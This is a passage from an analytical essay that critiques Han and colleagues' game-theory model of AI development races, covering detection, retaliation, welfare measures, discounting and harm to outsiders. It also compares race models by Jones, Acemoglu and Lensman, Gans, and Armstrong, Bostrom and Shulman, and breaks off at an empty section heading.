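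The effect is much stronger if a penalty lasts. Han and colleagues show that, in the long-race limit, losing market income for much of the race after one detection has the same effect as detection in every round, even if detection in any one round is unlikely. Unsafe developers then earn practically nothing, and safety is selected and collectively preferred at any setback probability.

### The case for promoting risk-taking

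At a setback probability of 0.4 and a detection probability of 0.1, each developer earns 1.19 per round if both are unsafe and 1.01 if both are safe. Yet developers choose safety 87% of the time. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should promote risk-taking in this zone, and suggest doing so by monitoring less.

Han and colleagues distinguish two situations. If the setback probability is low and detection is moderate, reducing detection moves the race into the innovation zone, where developers choose unsafe work without further encouragement. If the setback probability is intermediate and detection is already low, less monitoring makes unsafe work more common but does not remove the dilemma. More monitoring would remove it in both situations, by making safety collectively preferred, but developers would earn less than they could have by working unsafely. At high setback probabilities,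 where safety is preferred anyway, they find that developers earn most with an intermediate level of monitoring.

Less monitoring can bring a large gain in the low-risk situation. With a setback probability of 0.2 and a detection probability of 0.5, two unsafe developers earn 1.2 each per round. Without detection they earn 1.6 each, while two safe developers earn 1 each. Part of the increase from 1.2 to 1.6 comes from eliminating the rounds in which both unsafe developers are caught and nobody serves the market.

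In the intermediate-risk situation, however, monitoring is already low, so removing it has little effect. At a setback probability of 0.4, lowering the probability of detection from 0.1 to zero raises the long-run share of developers who are always unsafe only from 13% to 14%. A regulator who wanted developers to take more risks here would need a stronger measure, such as paying them to do so.

In *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, members of the group call long races "AI marathons" and short ones "AI sprints". They write that marathons need regulation less urgently, and that regulating them seemed excessive and could work against society's interests. One reason they give is that the winners of marathons were not always those who overlooked safety. In the model's payoffs, though, an unsafe developer always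 reaches the decisive lead before a safe one, however long the race. The safe developer does better in a marathon because winning it is worth so little.

The advice also applies to fewer long races than the article suggests. Without detection, requiring everyone to follow the precautions reduces developers' long-run earnings only if the setback probability is below 0.50. Above that level, safety is collectively preferred.

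In the long races modelled by Han and colleagues, speed contributes almost nothing to the gain from unsafe behaviour, although they describe this behaviour, which they want to promote, as speedy innovation. Two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones almost entirely because each saves the cost of safety. Both pairs share a market of the same size, and the prize that the unsafe pair reaches sooner is worth only about a hundredth of a unit per round. If faster development made the market grow, innovation would bring a benefit to weigh against the risk, but the model holds the market fixed.

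### The missing risk of retaliation

When the setback probability p_r is 0.4, a conditionally safe developer earns 2.00 per round against an always unsafe rival, while the rival earns 1.21. From the second round on, both ignore the precautions and divide the market equally. Their payoffs differ so much because Han and colleagues multiply only the always unsafe developer's payoff by 1 − p_r.

This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the risk grows with the share of unsafe rounds. If it does, the conditionally safe developer should face almost the full risk.

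The payoff is defensible if disaster strikes only winners, as the description by Cimpeanu and colleagues implies. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the risk also applies only to a player that wins or ties.

The rule makes little difference in a short race. In a long race, the runner-up has earned almost as much as the winner, yet the rule exempts it from a 40% chance of losing everything because it is half a step behind in a race of a million steps. If the disaster is a failed product or a laboratory accident, there is no obvious reason to spare the runner-up.

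Suppose instead that retaliation carries the same risk as any other unsafe work. Against one conditionally safe rival and one always unsafe rival, a conditionally safe developer now earns

(b/2 − c) + (1 − p_r) · b/2

and an always unsafe developer earns 2 · (1 − p_r) · b/2, as before. Conditional safety is risk-dominant when b/2 − c is greater than (1 − p_r) · b/2. This is precisely the condition for safety to be collectively preferred, so conditionally safe developers would hold off unsafe ones only where safety also earns the group more. The conditional threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.50, and the reversed dilemma disappears when there is no detection.

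The correction also matters at intermediate lengths. With the risk included, the conditional threshold is 0.65 at 10,000 rounds and 0.53 at 100,000, both above the collective threshold. A race of 10,000 rounds would have an ordinary dilemma between 0.45 and 0.65, where the original payoffs give none.

It also changes which strategy prevails in the simulated example. With a setback probability of 0.4, a detection probability of 0.1 and the same weak selection, the long-run share of always unsafe developers rises from 13% to about 73%. Unsafe work earns the group more at this risk, so imitation now mostly leads developers to what they collectively prefer, and a regulator has little need to encourage risk-taking.

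Han and colleagues come close to this result. When they let disasters harm the rivals of unsafe developers, and make the harm total, they find that the condition for conditional safety is the same as the one for collective preference. The two conditions match because the conditionally safe developer's income against an unsafe rival is now multiplied by 1 − p_r, exactly as if it bore the risk of its own unsafe work. Han and colleagues instead take the match as evidence that shared risk removes the dilemma by allowing more beneficial innovation.

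### The dilemma that detection creates

Even after correcting the risk of retaliation, developers are too careful in some cases. At a detection probability of 0.5, an always safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 1.8 against an unsafe one, or 2.8 in total. Before accounting for the risk of a setback, an always unsafe developer earns 1.2 against a safe rival and 1.5 against an unsafe one, or 2.7 in total. Unconditional safety is therefore risk-dominant even if the setback probability is zero. But two unsafe developers each earn more than two safe ones whenever the setback probability is below 0.33, because 1.5 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback is then greater than 1.

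Safety looks more profitable to each developer here than it is for the group, because detection transfers income between rivals. When an unsafe developer is caught, its safe rival receives the whole market for that round. The safe developer's gain comes entirely from the other's loss and adds nothing to their combined income.

Conditionally safe developers weaken this effect without removing it. At a setback probability of 0.2 and a detection probability of 0.5, with the risk of retaliation included, always-unsafe developers can displace conditionally safe ones but not always-safe ones. The population ends up all unsafe only about 11% of the time, although a group of unsafe developers would earn 1.2 per round and a group of safe ones 1. Under the standard values, unconditional safety produces a reversed dilemma when the detection probability is between about 0.18 and 0.71. Below this range,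 developers gain too much from unsafe work to stay safe, and above it, they lose so many rounds to detection that the group earns more by being safe.

The model therefore supports the advice to monitor less when detection is moderate and disasters are unlikely. However, this advice is based only on the developers' earnings. Customers stop using a product when they learn that it was made unsafely, and with less monitoring they would unknowingly keep using unsafely made products.

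Cimpeanu and colleagues studied long races of this kind on networks, with only always safe and always unsafe developers. Their reversed dilemma therefore does not depend on how retaliation is modelled. At a detection probability of 0.6 and a setback probability of 0.1, the group would earn more from unsafe work, but developers become safe when every one of them competes with all the others. The result changes very little on a regular grid, where each developer has the same number of rivals.

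On networks where a few developers, the hubs, have very many connections, however, unsafe work becomes much more common in long races, and Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that a regulator would hardly need to encourage it. A developer's success in these simulations is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so a hub looks much more successful to its neighbours than a developer with few rivals does. When the researchers divided payoffs by the number of rivals, the networks behaved almost like the grid. But unsafe work on these networks also sometimes spreads at risk levels where safe work would earn the group more.

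Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In long races, one such developer at the largest hub (0.1% of the population) was enough to make everyone safe in most runs. This is good when the setback probability is 0.3, because safety is collectively preferred, but at 0.1 it eliminates the gain from risk-taking. A regulator who imposes strict rules on only the most prominent company could therefore end up restricting a whole industry. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that conditional strategies might prevent this, but they did not test such strategies on networks.

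### How much is at stake

Even where the model favours more risk-taking, developers gain little per round from taking risks. In a race of a million rounds with a setback probability of 0.4 and no detection, each developer earns 1.20 per round if all are unsafe and 1.01 if all are safe. A regulator who wrongly insists on safety therefore lowers each developer's payoff by about 0.2 per round.

In a race of 100 rounds with a setback probability of 0.6, unregulated developers earn about 20 less per round than they could. With a setback probability of 0.4, as in the long-race example, they would earn 46.2 instead of 51, a loss of about 5. A regulator who mistakes a short race for a long one and relaxes the rules therefore does far more damage per round than one who makes the opposite mistake.

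As a share of income, the loss is larger in the long race. The 0.2 lost there is about a sixth of what developers could earn, while the 5 lost in the short race at the same risk is about a tenth. The long race also has many more rounds in which to lose it. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round throughout, and they acknowledge that the gains from unsafe work are much smaller in long races than in short ones.

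### More developers in the same market

With more than two developers, the long race seems to call for even more risk-taking. In the version for N developers, all of them share a market of fixed size, but each one that is safe pays the full safety cost. Without detection, safety is collectively preferred when

p_r > Nc/b

In a group, conditional safety means being safe only if everyone was safe in the previous round. It is risk-dominant when p_r is greater than c/b, whatever the number of developers, so the lower edge of the reversed dilemma stays the same as the group grows, while the upper edge rises. Han and colleagues used a market of 6 for their groups, which gives the following thresholds at a speed advantage of 1.5.

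| Number of developers | Income of each if all are safe | All safe earns more above | Always safe is risk-dominant above | Conditionally safe is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In the model, a regulator overseeing five developers should encourage unsafe work at any setback probability from 0.17 to 0.83. Even an 80% chance of losing everything would be better for the group than safe work, because each developer would have to spend 1 out of a market income of 1.2 on safety. With six developers, safe work would earn nothing, so no setback probability below 1 would justify it.

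This follows from the assumption that new developers add costs without adding customers. If the market grew in proportion to the number of developers, the collective threshold would not depend on that number. If developers could share safety test results, each would also have lower costs. If a market could not support five safe developers, some would probably leave, which the model does not allow.

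How the model treats retaliation matters even more in groups. With five developers, unconditional safety is risk-dominant only when disaster is almost certain, so only conditionally safe developers can keep the industry safe at lower risks. If their unsafe work carried the usual risk, their threshold would rise from 0.17 to 0.83, again equal to the collective one, and the reversed dilemma would disappear at low detection for any number of developers.

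### Disasters that reach safe rivals

In short races, the thresholds are the same whether or not a disaster also harms safe rivals. In long races, those rivals have market income to lose. The collective threshold stays at 0.50, but the other thresholds rise with γ, the fraction of its income that a safe rival loses in a disaster.

| Fraction lost by the rival (γ) | Always safe is risk-dominant above | Conditionally safe is risk-dominant above |
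|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

More dangerous technology therefore makes developers less careful. A safe developer pays for its precautions but still suffers when its rival has an accident, so those precautions protect it less than before. Han and colleagues consider this an improvement when the probability of a setback is below 0.50, because more developers then take risks that benefit the group. They conclude that shared disasters reduce the need for regulation in long races.

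As in short races, this conclusion depends on the assumption that one developer's disaster never harms an unsafe rival. Suppose instead that a disaster at either of two unsafe developers ruined both. Without detection, safety would then be collectively preferred above a setback probability of 0.29 instead of 0.50. The threshold for conditional safety would also be 0.29, because a retaliating developer would be exposed to its own disasters and its rival's. Following the original model and encouraging unsafe work at a setback probability of 0.4 would reduce developers' earnings from 1 per round to about 0.7.

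## What counts as social welfare, and how much the results depend on it

In the collective thresholds for both short and long races, social welfare is the developers' average payoff per round. Han and colleagues write that AI development should benefit developers and interested users, but the payoffs they use leave out what users gain or lose.

Other measures of welfare are at least as defensible, and some of them reverse the advice to regulators. Han and colleagues do not calculate these alternatives. The thresholds below come from changing one assumption at a time in their payoffs, with the usual values and no detection. Unless stated otherwise, developers still copy whoever earns most per round, so only the collective threshold changes.

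### Earnings per round or per race

In a race of 100 rounds, each of two safe developers earns 5,000 from the prize and 100 from the market after paying for safety, for a total of 5,100. Each of two unsafe developers also earns 5,000 from the prize, plus about 133 from the market over the 67 rounds it needs to finish. If nothing goes wrong, the totals are almost equal, but because the unsafe developers finish sooner, each earns 77 per round, compared with 51 for each safe developer.

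If we total each developer's earnings over one race instead of averaging them, safety is collectively preferred when

p_r > 1 − (B/2 + W(b/2 − c)) / (B/2 + (W/s) · b/2)

The next table compares this threshold with the original one. In the last column, unsafe developers keep earning 2 per round from the market after they finish, until the round when safe developers would have finished.

| Race length (rounds) | Average per round | Total over one race | Total, with market income continuing |
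|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Averaging suits developers who start another race as soon as one ends. Over 300 rounds, a safe pair completes three 100-round races and an unsafe pair completes four and a half. If disasters ruin a third of the unsafe pair's races, both pairs keep the prizes from three races, which is why the short-race threshold is about a third. This assumes that a developer can enter the next race after a disaster. If a disaster closed the company for good, the company would also lose all its later prizes, and the threshold would be lower.

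Adding up earnings over the whole race suits a race that happens only once, such as the race for the first treatment in a pandemic. A developer that finishes such a race early has no second prize to pursue, so speed is worth very little to the group. The exact threshold in the 100-round race is 0.006. At a setback probability of 0.1, a rule that made every developer act safely would lower average earnings per round but raise each developer's earnings over a single race from 4,620 to 5,100.

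Developers in this race still choose unsafe work at any setback probability up to 0.78, so almost all of that range becomes a dilemma. This limit falls to 0.66 if developers also judge one another by total earnings, but the innovation zone remains negligible. The warning that regulation can destroy valuable innovation in short races therefore depends on developers having another race to enter.

In the race of a million rounds, measuring welfare by total payoffs halves the collective threshold from 0.50 to 0.25. With the original payoffs, imitation also selects conditional safety above a risk of 0.25, so the reversed dilemma disappears. The two thresholds match only because of the values used. The collective threshold falls to 0.25 only because unsafe developers stop earning market income once their race is over, and it returns to 0.50 if the market continues. In a long race, a regulator would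 need to know what developers earn after the race before choosing between the two welfare measures.

### Discounting later income

Totals treat a prize in thirty years as equal to a prize tomorrow. Economists usually discount later income instead, at a rate r per unit of time, so that an amount received after time t counts for e^(−rt) of its face value. Two safe developers receive the prize after W rounds, and two unsafe ones receive it after W/s rounds and keep it with probability 1 − p_r. If we look only at the prize, safety is collectively preferred when

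p_r > 1 − e^(−rW(1 − 1/s))

Being unsafe saves a time of W(1 − 1/s), which is a third of the race when the speed advantage s is 1.5. The following table uses a discount rate of 5% a year.

| Time safe developers need | Time saved by unsafe work | Safety collectively preferred above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 months | 0.03 |
| 10 years | 3 years 4 months | 0.15 |
| 30 years | 10 years | 0.39 |

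Speed is worth more in a longer race because it brings the prize forward by more years. Averaging over rounds does not capture this, since it gives a threshold of 0.33 for the prize whether the race takes two years or thirty. At a discount rate of 5% a year, averaging and discounting give the same threshold for a race of about 24 years. Averaging overstates how much risk speed can justify in shorter races and understates it in longer ones. With a discount rate of zero, the threshold is also zero, as it is when we total the prize over one race.

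Discounting therefore seems to justify taking more risk in long races, except when the prize is so distant that it loses almost all its value. If developers discount income by 0.1% per round, the formula gives a threshold of 0.96 for a race of 10,000 rounds. But the formula leaves out income from the market, which makes up nearly all of the safe developers' discounted income in this race because their prize has lost more than 99.99% of its value. Including market income lowers the threshold to 0.50, the same as in the long race without discounting.

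A discount rate that makes sense for a company's income may be hard to defend for losses that fall on later generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. It points out that with positive discounting, early gains may outweigh the loss from extinction even when extinction is certain to come eventually.

### Harm and benefit to outsiders

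Han and colleagues acknowledge that a disaster may affect society as a whole, but their analysis of shared disasters covers only harm to safe rivals.

Let H be the loss that outsiders suffer when one developer has a disaster, divided by the number of rounds so that we can compare it with income per round. In a very long race, an unsafe developer with an unsafe rival then contributes (1 − p_r) · b/2 − p_r · H to welfare, and a safe one with a safe rival contributes b/2 − c. Safety is collectively preferred when

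p_r > c / (b/2 + H)

With the usual values this is 1/(2 + H). The developer loses its market income of 2 per round in a disaster, so an H of 2 means that outsiders lose as much as the developer. The last column applies the same ratios to the 100-round race, where an unsafe developer has 77 per round to lose.

| Outsiders' loss as a multiple of the developer's | H in the long race | Long-race threshold | Threshold at 100 rounds |
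|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 49 | 98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If outsiders lose m times as much as the developer, the threshold is the original one divided by 1 + m. The advice to promote risk-taking depends heavily on m. Without detection, the reversed dilemma in a very long race disappears once outsiders lose as much as the developer, and an ordinary dilemma replaces it if they lose more. When H is 8, for example, developers choose unsafe work at any setback probability up to 0.25, although safety is better for society above 0.10.

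Measuring social welfare by developers' earnings alone is reasonable only where accidents mostly hurt the company that has them, as when a product fails before anyone relies on it. A company can lose no more than it has, but a laboratory leak that starts an epidemic, or the failure of a widely used system, could cost the public many times that amount.

Developers also don't capture all the benefit they create. A new drug, for example, is worth more to patients than they pay for it, and faster development gets it to them sooner. Suppose users receive a benefit, net of what they pay, of u per round from each safe developer and s · u from each unsafe one. How this changes the threshold depends on whether users keep the benefit after a disaster.

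| Benefit to users per round (u) | Users keep it after a disaster | A disaster destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 2 | Unsafe preferred at any risk | 0.40 |
| 8 | Unsafe preferred at any risk | 0.36 |

If a disaster bankrupts the developer but leaves its useful products behind, users gain from speed and lose nothing from the disaster. Unsafe work is then better for society, whatever the probability of a setback, once users gain at least as much from a safe developer as that developer earns from the market. This would be a much stronger argument for risk-taking in long races than the saving in safety costs.

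If the disaster also destroys users' gains, increasing the benefit to users makes safety more attractive. Users get one and a half times as much from unsafe developers but risk losing all of it, so safety is better for them when the probability of disaster exceeds 0.33, the same threshold as for a short race. As users' share of the total grows, the overall threshold moves towards 0.33.

Harm and benefit can also cancel out. When users keep their gains and u and H are both 8, the threshold returns to 0.50. This does not support the original figure, because it holds only if the two effects happen to balance.

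### Risk that accumulates over the race

In Han and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster depends on the share of unsafe rounds rather than their number, so a developer that is always unsafe faces the same risk in a race of 100 rounds as in one of a million.

This makes sense if the danger lies in the finished product. A drug that skipped its trials may prove harmful when it goes on sale, whether it took two years to develop or ten. It makes less sense for laboratory accidents, thefts of dangerous material or failures of systems already in use, because each further round of unsafe work adds to the chance that one will happen.

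Suppose each unsafe round carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that wipes out everything the developer earns in the race. For an always unsafe developer, the total risk is then

1 − 0.999^(W/s)

The table compares this with the thresholds for each race length. All the other payoffs are the original ones, averaged per round.

| Race length (rounds) | Total risk if always unsafe | Safety collectively preferred above | Always safe is risk-dominant above | Zone |
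|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.78 | Innovation |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.75 | Dilemma |
| 10,000 | over 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.68 | Compliance |

The advice for short and long races is now reversed. In the 100-round race, unsafe work is so unlikely to end in disaster that developers as a group do better without precautions. From about 665 rounds, they would do better with precautions but still work unsafely. Beyond about 2,000 rounds, the risk is so high that even always-safe developers are favoured over always-unsafe ones. A regulator has no reason, at any race length, to promote risk-taking among developers who would otherwise be safe.

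These lengths depend on the hazard per unsafe round. At 0.01%, the 1,000-round race would have a total risk of 6% and fall in the innovation zone. But preserving the original advice requires an extremely low hazard. A million-round race would have a total risk between 0.25 and 0.50, where the reversed dilemma lies, only if the chance of disaster in each unsafe round were between about 0.4 and 1 in a million.

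A longer race need not have a higher total risk if each round is a smaller and less dangerous step. The case for relaxing the rules in long races requires the risk per round to fall roughly in proportion as the race gets longer.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The developers in the race model are risk-neutral, so they value an even chance of 100 as much as a certain 50. A large company with many projects may well reason this way. A society deciding whether to risk its own survival probably should not, because each gain in wealth adds less to people's wellbeing than the last, while a disaster would destroy all of it.

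The economist Charles Jones examined that choice for AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that using advanced AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a constant risk of human extinction. Society decides how long to use it. Using it a little longer is worthwhile as long as

(extinction risk per year) × (value of a year of life) < growth rate

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the United States today, from a year of life worth roughly $250,000 and annual consumption of about $40,000 per person.

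At a risk of 1% a year, the left-hand side is 6%, below the 10% growth rate, so society should start using AI. People value their lives more as they get richer, and society should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The results therefore depend on how soon that happens. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

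| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of AI use | Increase in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the left-hand side starts at 12% and society should not use AI at all, whichever of these coefficients applies. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. If the value people got from consumption were proportional to its amount, as the value of money is for developers in the race model, a year of life would always be worth only one year of consumption. Society should then keep using AI indefinitely at either level of risk, even though extinction would become almost certain.

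Jones also built a version in which society runs the risk only once, when it adopts AI. This one-time risk is closer to the setback probability in the race model. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting for each benefit.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
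|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When the coefficient is 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of death. On Jones's scale, being dead is worth 0, a year of life today is worth 6 and a year with infinite consumption is worth 7. A person should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven (14%) risk of death for that improvement alone. Ordinary growth would eventually bring half of the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7%.

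Longer lives, by contrast, make up for lost lives directly. If AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter. Placing more weight on the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a much lower discount rate, a coefficient of 2 and infinite consumption, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives, and rises from about 30% to 91% if it does.

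These limits are hard to apply to a race between drug companies, which does not risk extinction, but they show how much the innovation zone depends on how developers value money. Jones finds that, with a coefficient of 2 or more, even a fivefold increase in growth justifies a risk of less than 5% unless people also live longer. In the race model, a speed advantage of only 1.5 justifies a risk of 33%.

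Jones leaves out spending on safety, and notes that it might be best to delay AI until the risk can't be reduced any further. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the limits. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that extends his model, considers pauses before deployment. With a programming error corrected in August 2025, it finds that pausing is optimal for some parameter values.

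### Waiting to learn about the risk

In the race model, being slower is only a side effect of following the precautions and has no benefit of its own. Slowness could be beneficial in itself if society learned more about a technology's dangers while it waited.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) explore this possibility in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which models how fast an economy should adopt a new technology. They assume that the new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but that it may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot go back to the old one. The damage in each sector is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and in their main case it at least equals the technology's output.

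Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes people slightly more confident that none will. A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected cost of being unable to stop using it after a disaster. The least dangerous sectors therefore adopt first, and the most dangerous ones wait until a disaster looks very unlikely.

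In the numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology cannot abandon it, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and both technologies start equally productive.

| Growth of the new technology | First sectors adopt after | All sectors have adopted after |
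|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | about 18 years | about 40 years |
| 3.8% a year | about 9 years | almost 60 years |

Acemoglu and Lensman report the figures in the last column, and those in the middle column follow from their adoption rule. A faster-growing technology is worth using sooner in the safest sectors, but full adoption takes nearly 20 years longer because damage grows along with the technology. Damage that starts at one unit a year and grows at 2.6% forever has a present value of about 71 units. At 3.8% growth, the present value is 500 units. A short delay also loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

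The opposite happens in the short-race model, where a greater speed advantage always raises the level of risk that developers as a group should accept. The race model holds the size of the disaster fixed relative to earnings and excludes harm to outsiders. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth can justify faster adoption when damage is smaller than the technology's output.

Private firms adopt too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, firms take into account only the square root of the damage, so damage of 5 counts as about 2.2. The adoption rule then implies that all sectors adopt within roughly 30 years instead of about 40 at the lower growth rate, and within roughly 40 years instead of almost 60 at the higher one. The firms in the model are not racing for a prize, and competition to be first would probably make them adopt even earlier.

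A tax tailored to each sector could correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the possible damage. A uniform tax delays adoption without changing which sectors adopt first, and the sectors where a disaster would harm society most may be among those where it would harm firms least. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider banning the most dangerous uses until a disaster is sufficiently unlikely. They show that some policy of this kind improves on leaving firms alone.

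All of this assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made that assumption for simplicity and accept that early use might increase the risk or help people learn. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators learn about harms only from real use, the need to learn generally favours faster adoption, because people discover problems sooner. The argument is stronger if adoption is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before a product is on the market.

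Gans's examples are harms that people can observe and respond to while the damage is still limited. His argument is much weaker for a disaster that destroys a company, or worse, the first time it happens. The argument also supports using a technology to learn from it, which developers can do while following the precautions. In the race model, unsafe developers skip the testing that might reveal a danger early.

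Limited trials let regulators learn from an algorithm's use without exposing everyone to it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a regulator who is uncertain about the harm an algorithm might do. Taxing developers for the expected harm does not produce the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risk and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. The paper proposes that the regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the algorithm. In its model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society.

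## Race models built on other assumptions

In Han and colleagues' model, race length matters because a longer race spreads the prize over more rounds, until market income outweighs the prize. Other researchers have modelled races with no market income, with rivals who watch each other's progress, or with dangers that shrink as developers learn. Time means something different in almost all of these models. Several of them support the claim that developers take the most risk when the finish is near, but this applies to long races as well as short ones.

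### Close contests instead of short ones

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first powerful AI in which each team makes a single decision. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

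A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams do not care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with skimping on safety.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2 have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and both know this. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, the weaker team could win by choosing just under 0.2, and an almost one-in-five chance of success is better than the 0 it gets from losing. The stronger team therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead. The weaker team could then draw level only by giving up all precautions, which would gain it nothing. The stronger team wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

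The general rule follows from the same comparison. With a lead of Δ, the weaker team gets s − Δ by matching the leader's score and s(1 − e) by letting it win. The leader is safe from a challenge when

s ≤ Δ/e

so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

Now suppose each team knows only its own capability. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), which is c/2 here, so the stronger team chooses 0.75 and the weaker one 0.6. The stronger team still wins, but because it does not know how close its rival is, the chance of disaster is only 25%.

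If teams do not even know their own capability, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by a small amount would raise a team's chance of winning by half that amount, but it would also make the team less safe by the full amount in the half of races it would have won anyway, so the team would gain nothing.

Knowing a rival's capability can also make the race safer. If the two teams' capabilities were 1.5 and 0.3, a leader that knew both would take no risk, while a leader that knew only its own would accept a 25% chance of disaster. The next table averages over all possible capabilities, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for two teams.

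| Enmity | μ | Disaster risk, nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. If teams do know their own, whether it is safer for them to know their rivals' as well depends on the model's other parameters. When each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner is possible only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known to everyone, a reckless winner is possible whenever the two are close, which is fairly likely even if the range of possible capabilities is wide.

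Adding teams raises the risk except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. In that case, with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because with more teams the winner is more likely to be a strong one that doesn't need to take risks.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, finishing early has no value apart from beating a rival. Teams as a group therefore always do best with complete safety, and the model has no counterpart to Han and colleagues' innovation zone. The model also has no race length. The paper mentions duration only in its conclusion, where it describes teams gradually lowering their precautions in response to one another. If teams behaved like this, a longer race would be more dangerous, because a very short one could end before they had finished lowering their precautions.

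### How much a small lead is worth

A team with the highest score wins for certain in *Racing to the Precipice*. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where the e is the mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results for states that know each other's capabilities become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

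More decisive races are generally more dangerous, since a state has little reason to give up safety if the winner will be decided by luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for states that do not know their rival's capability, except where the risk is already zero. For states that do know it, they prove only that the risk is higher at the highest extreme of decisiveness than at the lowest. In their simulations with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

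Emery-Xu and colleagues use decisiveness to represent the stage of the race. They expect it to be low early on, when nobody knows which research will work, and high near the end. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast how long the work would take. It later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

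The example fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the war also made losing to Germany much more frightening, and higher enmity would have had the same effect. The model also holds decisiveness constant within each race, so the idea that danger grows as a race proceeds is an interpretation of the results. If that interpretation is right, the last years of a thirty-year race could be as dangerous as a two-year race.

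Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's work can cause the disaster. Suppose both states contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 1, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities. Each state then chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's work could cause the disaster, provided it would not have chosen full safety in that case. Its precautions reduce its performance as much as before but now address only half the risk.

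### The gap between rivals and the distance to the finish

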